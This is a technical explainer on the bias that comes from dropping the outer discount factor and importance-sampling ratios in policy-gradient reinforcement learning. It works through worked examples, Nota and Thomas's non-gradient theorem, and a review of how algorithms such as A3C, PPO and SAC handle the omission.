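# Bias from Dropped Discounts and Missing Importance Sampling in Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning

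## What an exact policy gradient requires

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that represent the agent's behaviour as a policy, a rule with adjustable parameters that gives the probability of each action in each situation. At each step, the algorithm estimates the gradient, which is the vector of rates at which the expected reward changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters a little in the direction that raises the expected reward. A theorem from the 1990s gives a formula for the gradient, but most implementations depart from it. Common ones leave out a discount factor, and many learn from data that another policy collected without fully reweighting them. The effect of each omission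 on learning depends on the purpose of the missing factor.

### States, returns and the two objectives

A simple example is a warehouse robot that starts at a dock, where it can lift a light box or drive on. Lifting the box gives a reward of 1 and ends the job. Driving on gives no reward and takes the robot to an empty aisle, where every action leads to a shelf with a heavy box. Lifting the heavy box gives a reward of 3, driving past it gives none, and the job ends either way.

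The robot's states are the dock, the aisle and the shelf, and its actions are lifting and driving on. An episode is one run from start to end. At step t, counting from 0, the agent observes the state Sₜ, takes the action Aₜ and receives the reward Rₜ. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s. Only two of these probabilities affect the robot's reward: p, the chance of lifting at the dock, and q, the chance of lifting at the shelf.

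The return from a step is the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Many algorithms discount it, which means that they multiply each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. This gives two objectives that a designer might want the policy to maximise, where E stands for the average over episodes:

J = E[R₀ + R₁ + R₂ + …]  (undiscounted)

J_γ = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]  (discounted)

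For the robot, J = p + 3(1 − p)q and J_γ = p + 3γ²(1 − p)q. With γ = 0.9, the heavy box has a discounted value of 2.43 from the dock, so the best policy drives on. With γ = 0.5, that value falls to 0.75, so the best policy for J_γ takes the light box and earns a reward of 1 instead of 3.

Few designers want J_γ for its own sake. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, remark that it corresponds to few real-world tasks, and *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) reports that most practitioners judge their agents by undiscounted return. They discount anyway because it makes learning easier. The effect of an action on a reward hundreds of steps later is hard to estimate, since every reward in between adds random variation to the return. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that discounting acts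 as if the process had a chance of at least 1 − γ of jumping back to a fixed restart state at every step, which shortens the stretches over which the learner adds up rewards.

Discounting also helps in ways less related to noise in the return. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for several methods of learning values, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit regularisation term to the loss, which guards against overfitting when data is scarce. The experiments in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch* used PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm) with discount factors from 0.95 to 1. Factors below 1 improved performance by more than lower variance alone could explain, and the evidence suggested that they also affect what the neural network learns to represent.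 Agents built on neural networks are commonly observed to train much more stably with a discount factor below 1, even when the objective is undiscounted, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes.

So γ has gone from being part of the task to being a setting that people tune. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) notes that a policy that is optimal for a small discount factor can be very poor under a large one, which is the danger for the robot at γ = 0.5.

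### The theorem, term by term

Write θ for the parameters and ∇ for the gradient with respect to them. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved for any differentiable policy, then reads as follows for the discounted objective:

∇J_γ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ∇log π(Aₜ|Sₜ) · Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ]

The middle factor, ∇log π(a|s), is the score. It is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a more likely in state s. The score equals ∇π divided by π, so it is large for actions that the policy seldom takes. Without this division, actions that the policy takes often would be reinforced more just because they appear more often in the data.

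Q(s, a) is the action value, the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Multiplying the score by the action value pushes the policy towards each action in proportion to that expected return.

What remains is the average over states and the factor γᵗ, which belong together. The same theorem in another form is

∇J_γ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a), with d(s) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(Sₜ = s).

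Here d is the discounted state distribution, which counts how often the policy visits each state, weighting a visit at step t by γᵗ. Some authors multiply d by a constant so that it sums to one; *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), for instance, uses 1 − γ. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, point out that this rescaling preserves the direction of the gradient, although in episodic tasks the scaling factor can depend on the policy. The undiscounted state distribution counts every visit equally. If the policy always drives on and γ = 0.9, the discounted weights of dock, aisle and shelf are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the undiscounted weights are all 1.

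The γᵗ comes out of the differentiation. Let V(s) be the expected discounted return from state s, which is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions. By the product rule its gradient has two parts:

∇V(s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a) + Σₐ π(a|s) ∇Q(s, a)

The first part is the effect of choosing actions differently in s. The second part contains ∇Q(s, a). Since the immediate reward does not depend on θ, ∇Q(s, a) is γ times the average of ∇V over the states that can follow. Applying the product rule to that ∇V gives the effect of choosing differently one step later, multiplied by γ, plus a remainder multiplied by γ². Repeating this to the end of the episode gives one term per step, and the term for step t is multiplied by γᵗ.

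The formula contains no derivative of the environment's behaviour. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the log-probability of an episode is a sum of policy terms and environment terms, and the environment terms do not contain θ, so their derivatives are zero. An agent can therefore follow the gradient even if it can only sample from the environment.

The formula also contains no derivative of the state distribution, which is more surprising, because changing the policy changes which states the agent reaches. If the robot lifts less often at the dock, it gets to the shelf more often. The action value of driving on at the dock accounts for this effect because it includes the rewards the robot receives later. But the formula gives the correct gradient only if every state has exactly the weight that the derivation gives it.

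### The inner and the outer discount

The discount factor thus enters the update in two places, and a three-step episode shows both. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, or *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) for short, reaches the formula by multiplying the sum of all the scores in an episode by the discounted sum of all its rewards. Products that pair an action with an earlier reward average to zero, because an action cannot alter a reward that the agent already has. With ψₜ for the score at step t, what is left is

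ψ₀ (R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂) + γ ψ₁ (R₁ + γR₂) + γ² ψ₂ R₂

Inside the brackets, γ discounts each reward by how long after the action it arrives. This inner discount is part of the return. The factors 1, γ and γ² in front of the terms are the outer discount, which shrinks the whole contribution of later actions.

The exact update needs both discounts to give each reward the same weight it has in the objective. For example, the objective weights R₂ by γ², and the update credits every earlier action for R₂ with that same weight. R₂ appears in three terms of the sum. Its factor of γ² comes entirely from the inner discount in the first term, from one factor of γ in each discount in the second, and entirely from the outer discount in the third. Common algorithms keep the inner discount and omit the outer one.

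The robot's gradient has the same structure. Differentiating J_γ gives 1 − 3γ²q for the parameter p and 3γ²(1 − p) for the parameter q. Both contain γ², but for different reasons. At the dock, γ² is an inner discount because the heavy box is two steps ahead. At the shelf, the reward for lifting is immediate, so the inner discount has no effect, and γ² appears because the robot reaches the shelf at step 2.

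An algorithm that gets all of this right on average has the standard guarantees of gradient ascent. Nota and Thomas list the conditions, which include a smooth objective that is bounded above, suitable step sizes and well-behaved noise. Under these conditions, the gradient converges to zero, and if the parameters converge to a finite point, that point is stationary, meaning that no small change improves the objective to first order. The point may be only a local optimum, so the theorem does not guarantee the best policy.

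### Actor and critic

The action values are unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate them. The simplest estimate of Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) is the return that followed the action. Using it gives REINFORCE, the oldest of the well-known policy-gradient algorithms. Its gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy.

Actor-critic methods learn both a policy, called the actor, and a critic, which estimates the expected return from a state or from an action in a state. A critic can help in two ways. First, it can provide a baseline. The method subtracts the critic's estimate of V(s) from the return, so that the actor learns from whether the return was better or worse than usual. This leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and any factor that multiplies all of them equally drops out. The difference Q(s, a) −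 V(s) is the advantage of the action.

The second use replaces part of the return. In place of all the later rewards, the actor takes one reward plus the critic's forecast from the next state, and the update at step t becomes

γᵗ · ∇log π(Aₜ|Sₜ) · (Rₜ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ))

where V now stands for the critic's estimate. The two discounts survive the change: the inner one stands in front of the forecast, the outer one in front of everything. This version is far less noisy, but any error in the critic now leaks into the actor's average update. Practical algorithms often mix forecasts over several horizons to trade the one defect against the other.

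Sutton and colleagues proved that an approximate critic can replace the true action values without introducing any error into the gradient if two conditions hold. The critic's gradient with respect to its own parameters must equal the policy's score, and the critic must have converged to the best least-squares fit, with states weighted by d. Its remaining errors are then orthogonal to every direction in which the policy can change, so they cancel in the sum. Most critics in use are general neural networks that do not meet the first condition, so the result serves more as a benchmark than as a description of practice.

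### Learning from another policy's data

Everything so far assumes on-policy learning, in which the policy that the algorithm improves also collects the data. In off-policy learning, the algorithm improves a target policy π using data collected by a separate behaviour policy b, which may be an older version of π, a more exploratory policy, or a human expert. This lets the algorithm use each piece of experience many times, and lets an agent learn about actions without trying them often.

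The averages in the theorem are averages over π's actions, however, and the data contain b's. For any quantity f that depends on the action, the identity

Σₐ π(a|s) f(a) = Σₐ b(a|s) · [π(a|s) / b(a|s)] · f(a)

turns one average into the other. The fraction in brackets is the importance ratio, and weighting data by it is importance sampling. An action that π takes twice as often as b gets double weight, and one that π takes half as often gets half. The identity holds only if b sometimes takes every action that π might take. Had an earlier controller always lifted the light box at the dock, its logs would contain nothing about the shelf, and no weights could put it there.

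A single ratio corrects for only one action, but the policy gradient also needs corrections for b's earlier actions, which determined how often the data visit a state, and its later actions, which shaped the return. To correct the product of the score at step t and a reward at a later step k, the algorithm multiplies it by the ratios for all actions from step 0 to step k. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, so the algorithm still needs no model of the environment. Many algorithms omit some or all of these ratios.

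Their reason is the high variance of the product of ratios. Each ratio averages exactly one over b's actions, and so does a product of any number of them, which is why the method is correct on average. But a product of many ratios tends to be either tiny or huge. If the ratios at different steps were independent, one plus the variance of the product would equal the product, over all the steps, of one plus the variance of each ratio. That number grows exponentially with the length of the episode unless the two policies become nearly identical. In practice, a handful of episodes then carry nearly all the weight. Because the weights multiply the parameter update, one such episode can move the policy far from where it was.

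### Bias, variance and a wrong reward

A missing factor makes an update biased, which is a different problem from high variance. Variance measures how much the update scatters from one batch of data to the next, while bias is the gap between the average update and the true gradient. Averaging over a hundred times as many independent episodes divides the variance by a hundred but leaves the bias unchanged. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues analyse the average biased update directly, without sampling, and Nota and Thomas do the same in their examples, so any failure in these analyses cannot be due to sampling noise.

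Bias from an inaccurate critic can shrink as the critic improves, but an update that lacks γᵗ or an importance ratio may remain biased even with a perfect critic and unlimited data.

Bias is also relative to an objective. An exact gradient of J_γ is unbiased for J_γ but generally biased for J. A robot that learns to take the light box at γ = 0.5 may be correctly optimizing an objective that gives little weight to later rewards.

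A wrongly specified reward is a different fault from a biased update. Suppose the warehouse wants the heavy box lifted, but the designer has mistakenly set the reward for the light one at 5. An exact algorithm with endless data will learn to lift the light box because that earns more reward, and the repair is to change the reward. A biased update can move the policy away from the behaviour that earns more reward even when the reward is correct. Someone who sees only the finished behaviour may be unable to tell the two cases apart.

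### One parameter per state, or shared parameters

How much harm a wrong weight does depends heavily on whether states share parameters. In a tabular policy, each state has its own parameters, as with the robot's p and q. Changing q affects only what the robot does at the shelf. If an algorithm multiplies the shelf's part of the gradient by the wrong positive number, q still moves up, as it should, but too fast or too slowly.

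Most problems of interest have far too many states for a table. Sutton and colleagues set up their theorem for policies with far fewer parameters than states, usually neural networks. Such a policy shares parameters across states, so a change that improves its behaviour in one state alters its behaviour in others. Nota and Thomas point out that the same thing happens when the agent cannot fully observe the state, because it must then treat states that look alike in the same way.

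Suppose the robot cannot tell the dock from the shelf and has a single probability ℓ of lifting any box in front of it. The derivative of J_γ with respect to ℓ is the sum of a dock part, 1 − 3γ²ℓ, and a shelf part, 3γ²(1 − ℓ). With γ = 0.9 and ℓ above about 0.41, the dock part is negative, because lifting the light box forfeits the heavy one, while the shelf part is positive. The two parts cancel at ℓ ≈ 0.71, which maximizes J_γ for this policy. A different weight on the shelf part would change the value of ℓ at which they cancel.

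## What the update computes when the outer discount is dropped

Leaving out the factor γᵗ turns the formula of the policy gradient theorem into the discount-dropped update:

F = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(Aₜ|Sₜ) · Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ]

The action value Q still contains the inner discount. For the robot with a single probability ℓ of lifting any box, the dock part of the update stays at 1 − 3γ²ℓ, while the shelf part grows from 3γ²(1 − ℓ) to 3(1 − ℓ). With γ = 0.9, the two parts now cancel at ℓ ≈ 0.74. The best value is about 0.71 for the discounted objective J_γ and about 0.67 for the undiscounted objective J, so the robot settles above both. J_γ falls only slightly, from 1.210 to 1.208. Still, the update maximises neither objective, which raises the question of whether it maximises some third one.

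### A sum of value gradients

Nota and Thomas answer the question by first rewriting the update. The true gradient of J_γ is the average of ∇V(s) over the states in which an episode can start, because V(s) is the expected discounted return from s. Let d₀(s) be the probability of starting in s, and n(s) the expected number of visits to s after step 0. Their Lemma 4.3 then reads

F = Σₛ w(s) ∇V(s), with w(s) = d₀(s) + (1 − γ) n(s).

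The proof is a matter of counting. Each ∇V(s) is itself a sum over the steps that follow s, in which the action k steps later carries the weight γᵏ. The action at step i therefore appears once for every state that the agent has visited up to then. The start state contributes the weight γⁱ, and the state at a later step t contributes (1 − γ)γⁱ⁻ᵗ. These add up to

γⁱ + (1 − γ)(γⁱ⁻¹ + … + γ + 1) = γⁱ + (1 − γⁱ) = 1,

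which is the weight that the discount-dropped update gives to every step. At step 2 with γ = 0.9, for example, the contributions are 0.81, 0.09 and 0.10.

The update raises the discounted return from the start state. It also raises the discounted return from every later state the agent visits, with weight 1 − γ per visit. In long episodes, the later states dominate. With γ = 0.99, a hundred later visits together have the same weight as the start state, and a thousand have ten times as much.

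The weights w(s) depend on the policy through n(s), but the lemma's formula contains no derivative of w. If the weights were constant, the formula would be the gradient of a sensible objective, Σₛ w(s)V(s).

### Why no objective has this gradient

The Clairaut–Schwarz theorem provides a test for whether F is a gradient. If F is the gradient of a smooth function f of the parameters θ₁ and θ₂, the derivative of F's first component with respect to θ₂ must equal the derivative of its second component with respect to θ₁, because both are the same mixed second derivative of f.

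Applying the test to Lemma 4.3 gives two sums. The first contains the second derivatives of V and passes. The second multiplies the derivative of w(s) with respect to one parameter by the derivative of V(s) with respect to the other, and this product need not stay the same when the parameters are swapped. To prove that the update fails the test, Nota and Thomas need one task in which the two orders of differentiation give different results.

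Their task has two states. The agent starts in the first, where one action leads to the second state and the other ends the episode without reward. In the second state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the episode ends either way. Under the tabular policy, the agent moves from the first state to the second with probability σ(θ₁) and, once there, takes the rewarded action with probability σ(θ₂). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, whose derivative σ′ is positive everywhere.

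The values of the two states are γσ(θ₁)σ(θ₂) and σ(θ₂), and their weights are 1 and (1 − γ)σ(θ₁). For the first component of the update, only the first state's value matters, because θ₁ has no effect on the value of the second state:

F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂)

Both states contribute to the second component:

F₂ = γσ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) + (1 − γ)σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

The derivative of F₁ with respect to θ₂ is γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), and the derivative of F₂ with respect to θ₁ is σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). They differ by (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which is positive for every γ < 1 and all θ₁ and θ₂. So no function has F as its gradient, which is Theorem 4.4.

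At γ = 0.9 and θ = (0, 0), both probabilities are 0.5 and both derivatives are 0.25.

| Direction at θ = (0, 0), γ = 0.9 | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of J_γ | 0.1125 | 0.1125 |
| Discount-dropped update | 0.1125 | 0.125 |
| Gradient of J | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The update's first component comes from the gradient of the discounted objective and its second from the gradient of the undiscounted one, because the inner discount still shrinks the reward at the first state but no discount applies at the second.

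If F were the gradient of a function, integrating F along a path would give the change in that function, so the integral around any closed path would be zero. On one such path, the first probability rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the second does the same, the first returns to 0.25, and then the second does too. With γ = 0.9, the four legs contribute 0.1125, 0.375, −0.3375 and −0.125, which sum to 0.025. An objective with gradient F would therefore need two different values for the same policy, so no such objective exists.

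### How far the theorem reaches

In 2020, Nota and Thomas said their result applied to nearly all state-of-the-art policy-gradient methods. Their October 2026 revision is more careful and limits the theorem to episodic tasks, on-policy data and exact action values. The theorem shows that the update is not a gradient in general, but it may still be one in some tasks. For the two-state example, the revised proof is as strong as it could be, because it also rules out any objective whose gradient matches the update only in a small region of the parameters.

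There are simple exceptions, in which the update is the gradient of some function. When γ = 1, dropping the discount changes nothing. If the policy doesn't affect which states come up, the weights w(s) are constants, and Σₛ w(s)V(s) is an objective with the right gradient. A policy with one parameter also always passes, because the test compares two parameters and any continuous function of a single variable is the derivative of another function. For the robot that cannot distinguish the dock from the shelf, that other function at γ = 0.9 is 4ℓ − 2.715ℓ², which peaks at ℓ = 0.74, though no designer specified it as the objective.

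An update that fails the test can still learn well. In the two-state example, both components of F are always positive, so both probabilities keep rising towards 1, which is the best policy under either objective. Wang and colleagues prove convergence to the optimal value for tabular policies more generally, under conditions on how the agent reaches each state. Nota and Thomas give an example in which the update drives a policy to the lowest possible return, but that policy has only one parameter, so an objective for the update formally exists. Being a gradient guarantees only that the updates climb one fixed function. The theorem removes that guarantee but does not establish where the updates go instead.

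### The average-reward reading

According to an account that was already popular before the theorem, the update optimises the average reward per step, and the discount only reduces noise. This account applies to continuing tasks, which never end and have no special start state. In such a task, the stationary distribution μ(s) is the long-run share of time that the agent spends in state s. Thomas (2012) argued in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* that algorithms without the outer discount behave more like methods for average reward than methods for discounted return.

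The argument starts from an identity that Thomas credits to Kakade. For any γ below 1,

average reward = (1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s)V(s).

If the agent's state follows the stationary distribution now, it does so at every later step, so each later reward has the same mean. The discounted sum of these means is that mean divided by 1 − γ. The discount factor therefore only rescales the objective, and a designer may choose it freely.

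It does not cancel out of the update. Differentiating the right-hand side gives two terms:

(1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s)∇V(s) + (1 − γ) Σₛ V(s)∇μ(s)

Thomas shows that the discount-dropped update, with states weighted by μ, equals the first term and omits the second, which accounts for the policy's effect on where the agent spends its time. The biased algorithms therefore follow the average-reward gradient whenever Σₛ V(s)∇μ(s) = 0. He proves this for natural gradients, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's action probabilities instead of its parameters, but the condition is the same. It holds if the policy cannot change the stationary distribution or if every state has the same value, but most tasks worth learning have neither property.

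However, the condition nearly holds when the discount factor is close to 1. The value of each state is the average reward divided by 1 − γ, plus a remainder that stays bounded as γ rises. The first term is the same for all states and drops out, because the shares μ(s) always sum to one and their derivatives therefore sum to zero. The remainder does not drop out, but it is multiplied by 1 − γ, which approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

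The GPOMDP algorithm estimates the gradient of average reward from a single long run. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) proves that its expected estimate tends to the true gradient as the discount factor γ tends to 1, and that the two are close once 1/(1 − γ) exceeds the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps the process needs to forget where it started. According to *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011), the bias is proportional to the mixing time multiplied by 1 − γ, and the variance to 1/(1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 would then cut the bias to a tenth and multiply the variance by a hundred.

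Kakade (2001), in *Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards*, showed that GPOMDP's biased gradient is the exact gradient of a related discounted problem, and he bounded the quality of the optima it leads to. Thomas's first term suggests how this result and the theorem can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. If μ is held fixed at its current value and episodes start from that distribution, the gradient of the discounted return is Σₛ μ(s)∇V(s), which is the update up to a constant. Each update therefore follows the gradient of an objective. But the update also changes the policy, which changes μ, so the next update follows the gradient of a slightly different objective.

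The average-reward interpretation is of little use for episodic tasks. Formally, an episode that has ended stays forever in a final state with no reward, so the long-run average is zero for every policy, as Thomas points out. Joining the episodes end to end and measuring reward per step gives a different objective from return per episode. For example, the warehouse robot earns 1 in one step with the light box and 3 in three steps with the heavy one. If it always lifts at the shelf, its reward per step is 1 whatever it does at the dock.

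Thomas's own experiment is episodic as well. The state moves from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 regardless of the action, the penalty at each step is the squared distance between action and state, and the policy has one parameter θ, the mean of its action in all states. Without discounting, the best θ is 0.5. With discounting, the early states count for more, and the best θ for J_γ falls to about 0.45 at γ = 0.995 and to about 0.01 at γ = 0.5. The θ found by the algorithms with the outer discount fell with this optimum, as did the θ found by a plain hill-climbing search, while the algorithms without the outer discount stayed near 0.5. This shows that the discount-dropped update was not optimising J_γ. It is weaker evidence that the update optimises average reward, because the policy in this task does not affect the states, so the update is also the exact gradient of the undiscounted return.

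### The undiscounted reading

The second account covers episodic tasks directly. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) treats the update as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return J. On this view, omitting the outer γᵗ is correct, and the error comes from the inner discount.

His starting point is that J can be written exactly with discounted values, whatever the discount factor:

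J = Σₛ w(s)V(s)

The weights w(s) are those of Lemma 4.3. They arise because the expected reward at a step is the value of the current state minus γ times the value of the next. In the sum over an episode, each state after the first appears once as the current state, with weight 1, and once as the next state, with weight −γ, for a total weight of 1 − γ. The start state appears only as a current state, so it keeps its full weight. In the two-state example, J = γσ(θ₁)σ(θ₂) + (1 − γ)σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), and γ cancels, as it should.

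The product rule then gives

∇J = Σₛ w(s)∇V(s) + Σₛ V(s)∇w(s) = F + (1 − γ) Σₛ V(s)∇n(s).

The final sum is the missing state-weight term. It has the same form as the term Thomas found for continuing tasks, and it is the credit actions should get for leading the agent into valuable states, beyond what the discounted action values already include. In the two-state example, it equals (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) for θ₁ and zero for θ₂. At θ = (0, 0), the θ₁ value is 0.0125, which is the difference between the second and third rows of the table.

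The term's effect depends on the discount factor. Let p be the tabular robot's chance of lifting the light box. If the robot always lifts at the shelf, the derivative of J with respect to p is −2. The update's component for p is −1.43 at γ = 0.9, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude. At γ = 0.5 it is +0.25, so the robot learns to lift the light box. Restoring the outer discount would not help here, because the dock is the first state and its outer discount is 1.

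Nota proves that the missing term is at most a constant times 1 − γ. The constant is the number of states, times the largest possible return, times a bound on how fast the expected visits change with the parameters. He derives this last bound step by step through the episode, multiplying at each step by the number of states times the number of actions, and calls the result crude. Even with two states and two actions, it more than quadruples at every step. The bound on the missing term does shrink in proportion to 1 − γ, but for a long episode it is far too loose to show that a particular value such as 0.99 is safe.

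Nota derives a convergence result from the bound. Suppose the step size shrinks according to the usual conditions for gradient ascent, and γ rises towards 1 so that 1 − γ shrinks at least in proportion to the step size. The error then fades fast enough for the gradient of J to converge to zero. If the step size is 1/i at the i-th update, the discount factor must be at least about 1 − 1/i, up to a constant, which means 0.99 after a hundred updates and 0.999 after a thousand. Setting γ = 1 from the beginning would also satisfy the condition. The reason to start lower is to reduce variance, which the theorem doesn't address because it uses expected updates. The theorem also requires a bound on the policy's score that, as Nota concedes, standard neural networks rarely satisfy.

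Most practitioners fix γ and leave it there. For that case, Wang and colleagues compare the update with the gradient of J_γ, after rescaling the state weights on both sides to sum to one. In episodic tasks the gap is at most

2 · G · A · Rₘₐₓ · L² · (1 − γ),

where G bounds the derivatives of the policy, A is the number of actions, Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward and L is an upper bound on the expected length of an episode. If the objective is also smooth and the step sizes are small enough, the biased updates keep returning to points at which the exact rescaled gradient is about that small or smaller. The factor L² deserves attention. No action value can exceed Rₘₐₓ · L in size, so the gap could never be more than 2 · G · A · Rₘₐₓ · L in any case, and the bound improves on this only when 1/(1 − γ) is greater than L. With γ = 0.99, that means episodes shorter than about 100 steps. The condition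 closely resembles the one for GPOMDP, with episode length in place of mixing time.

Nota's account describes episodic learning better than the other does, because it is an exact identity with an explicit error and does not require a stationary distribution. Neither account supports the claim that the update optimises its objective at a fixed discount factor below 1.

### What published algorithms do

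Nota and Thomas also checked how common the omission is and whether researchers knew of it. To avoid hand-picking papers, they took every policy-gradient algorithm in stable-baselines, a popular open-source library: A3C (with its variant A2C), ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, SAC, TD3 and TRPO. For each, they read the pseudocode and theoretical sections of the original paper and several public implementations. For five of the eight, they also read code from the original authors or their organisations.

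All eight algorithms omit the outer discount, and only one of the eight papers points out that this biases the update. In the revised count, two papers make false claims about the gradient, down from three in 2020. Mnih and colleagues, in the 2016 paper on A3C, defined the return as the discounted sum of rewards from step t onward and called the score times that return an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected return. Wu and colleagues, in the 2017 paper on ACKTR, set the gradient of the expected discounted return equal to a sum of scores times advantages, without the factor γᵗ.

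The 2020 list of errors also included SAC, although Haarnoja and colleagues had been unusually open about the missing discount. They wrote that such methods typically do not discount the state distribution and so do not optimise the true discounted objective. They added that the methods optimise average reward instead, citing Thomas but omitting the condition he attached to that claim. Other papers avoided mistakes mainly by being vague. The ACER paper, for example, lists several quantities that can replace the advantage "without introducing bias", which is true only in the sense that they add no further bias to an already biased update.

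The outer discount is often dropped without anyone deciding to drop it. As Wang and colleagues describe, a typical implementation runs the current policy, stores the visited states in a buffer and samples small batches from it uniformly. Every visit then counts equally unless someone adds code to record the time step and apply γᵗ.

Although all eight lack the factor, Theorem 4.4 does not necessarily apply to all of them, and the revision withdraws more from the 2020 paper on this point than on any other. PPO collects a batch of data and builds a surrogate objective in which the recorded states and advantage estimates are fixed numbers. It then improves the policy on that surrogate over several passes before collecting new data. The surrogate is an ordinary function with an ordinary gradient. The theorem concerns the case where the states and action values change with the policy, so it does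 not rule out a surrogate for each batch or describe how PPO changes the policy over several passes on the same batch.

TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) limits how far the action probabilities may move in one update. To do this, it multiplies the estimated gradient by a matrix that depends on the parameters, which changes the cross-derivatives. After this multiplication, even the exact gradient of J_γ usually fails the symmetry test, although it still points uphill on J_γ. The test therefore cannot distinguish sound TRPO updates from unsound ones.

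SAC (soft actor-critic) differs even more, because it learns from a replay buffer, a store of experience from earlier policies, and its objective includes a bonus for keeping the policy random. The states in the buffer follow neither the discounted nor the undiscounted state distribution of the current policy. Nota and Thomas make the same point about TD3, where averaging over a replay buffer does not estimate F without further assumptions about how the buffer's states relate to those the policy visits.

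## How a correct reward can lead to the worst policy, and when it does not

An agent can still learn something useful from an update that is not a gradient. TD(0), a standard method for training a critic, moves each value estimate towards the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Nota and Thomas point out that its expected update is generally not a gradient either. Yet TD(0) converges to a single point under standard conditions if the data is on-policy and the critic is linear in its parameters. At that point, the critic's error is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest error such a critic could have.

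Nota and Thomas ask whether the discount-dropped update has a comparable guarantee. They require only that the policy it converges to be better than a pessimal policy, one with the lowest achievable return, under at least one of the two objectives J and J_γ. They then construct a task in which the update does not meet this requirement.

### The pessimal example

Every episode has three steps. The agent makes one choice in the first state and another in the second, and the second choice determines which of two final states it reaches.

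| State | Action a₁ | Action a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First | reward +1 | reward −1 |
| Second | reward −2, then the good last state | reward +2, then the bad last state |
| Good last state | reward +100 | reward +100 |
| Bad last state | reward −100 | reward −100 |

The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses a₁ with the same probability p = σ(θ) in every state. The discount factor is 0, so the discounted return is the first reward, and J_γ = 2p − 1. The undiscounted return is J = 198p − 99. Both increase with p, and always choosing a₁ is optimal among all policies under both objectives, with a discounted return of 1 and an undiscounted return of 99.

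With γ = 0, the value of an action is its immediate reward. The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so each state's part of the update is p(1 − p) times the difference in value (a₁ minus a₂). In the first state, the difference is 1 − (−1) = 2. In the second, it is −2 − 2 = −4, because the inner discount removes the 100 that follows. In the last states, it is zero.

| In units of p(1 − p) | First state | Second state | Sum |
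|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of J_γ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Discount-dropped update | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Gradient of J | 2 | 196 | 198 |

The update is therefore −2p(1 − p), which is negative for every θ, while both true gradients are positive. Nota and Thomas prove that p converges to 0 if the step sizes are positive and add up to infinity. Every update decreases θ. If θ approached a finite limit, p(1 − p) would stay above some positive number, and because the step sizes add up to infinity, the updates would carry θ past that limit. So θ goes to minus infinity and p goes to 0.

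In the limit, the returns are −1 and −99. No policy could earn less, even one that could choose a different action in each state, because the first reward is never below −1 and the other two add up to either 98 or −98. The decline is not especially slow. From p = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, p falls to 0.1 after about 66 updates, and the undiscounted return is then −79.

The missing state-weight term accounts for the whole difference between the update and the gradient of J. That term is (1 − γ) Σₛ V(s)∇n(s), where n(s) is the expected number of visits to s after the first step. The agent always visits the second state once, so only the last states contribute. It reaches the good one with probability p and the bad one with probability 1 − p, which gives

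100 · p(1 − p) + (−100) · (−p(1 − p)) = 200p(1 − p).

Adding this to −2p(1 − p) gives 198p(1 − p), the gradient of J. The omitted term is a hundred times as large as the update and has the opposite sign.

### Ordinary short-sightedness

Nota and Thomas contrast this task with one in which discounting leads to a poor undiscounted return for the familiar reason that it favors a smaller, earlier reward. In the first state, a₁ gives a reward of 1 immediately, while a₂ leads to a reward of 2 two steps later. No other choice matters. With γ = 1/2, the later reward has a discounted value of 1/2, so if p is the probability of choosing a₁, J_γ = 1/2 + p/2 and J = 2 − p. The discount-dropped update is p(1 − p)/2, so p rises to 1, which gives the best discounted return and the worst undiscounted one.

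The only choice that matters comes at step 0, so the update equals the exact gradient of J_γ. The outer discount therefore does not affect this result, just as it did not affect the warehouse robot that takes the light box at γ = 0.5. Raising γ above about 0.71 fixes this task, but for any γ below 1, a long enough delay causes the same problem.

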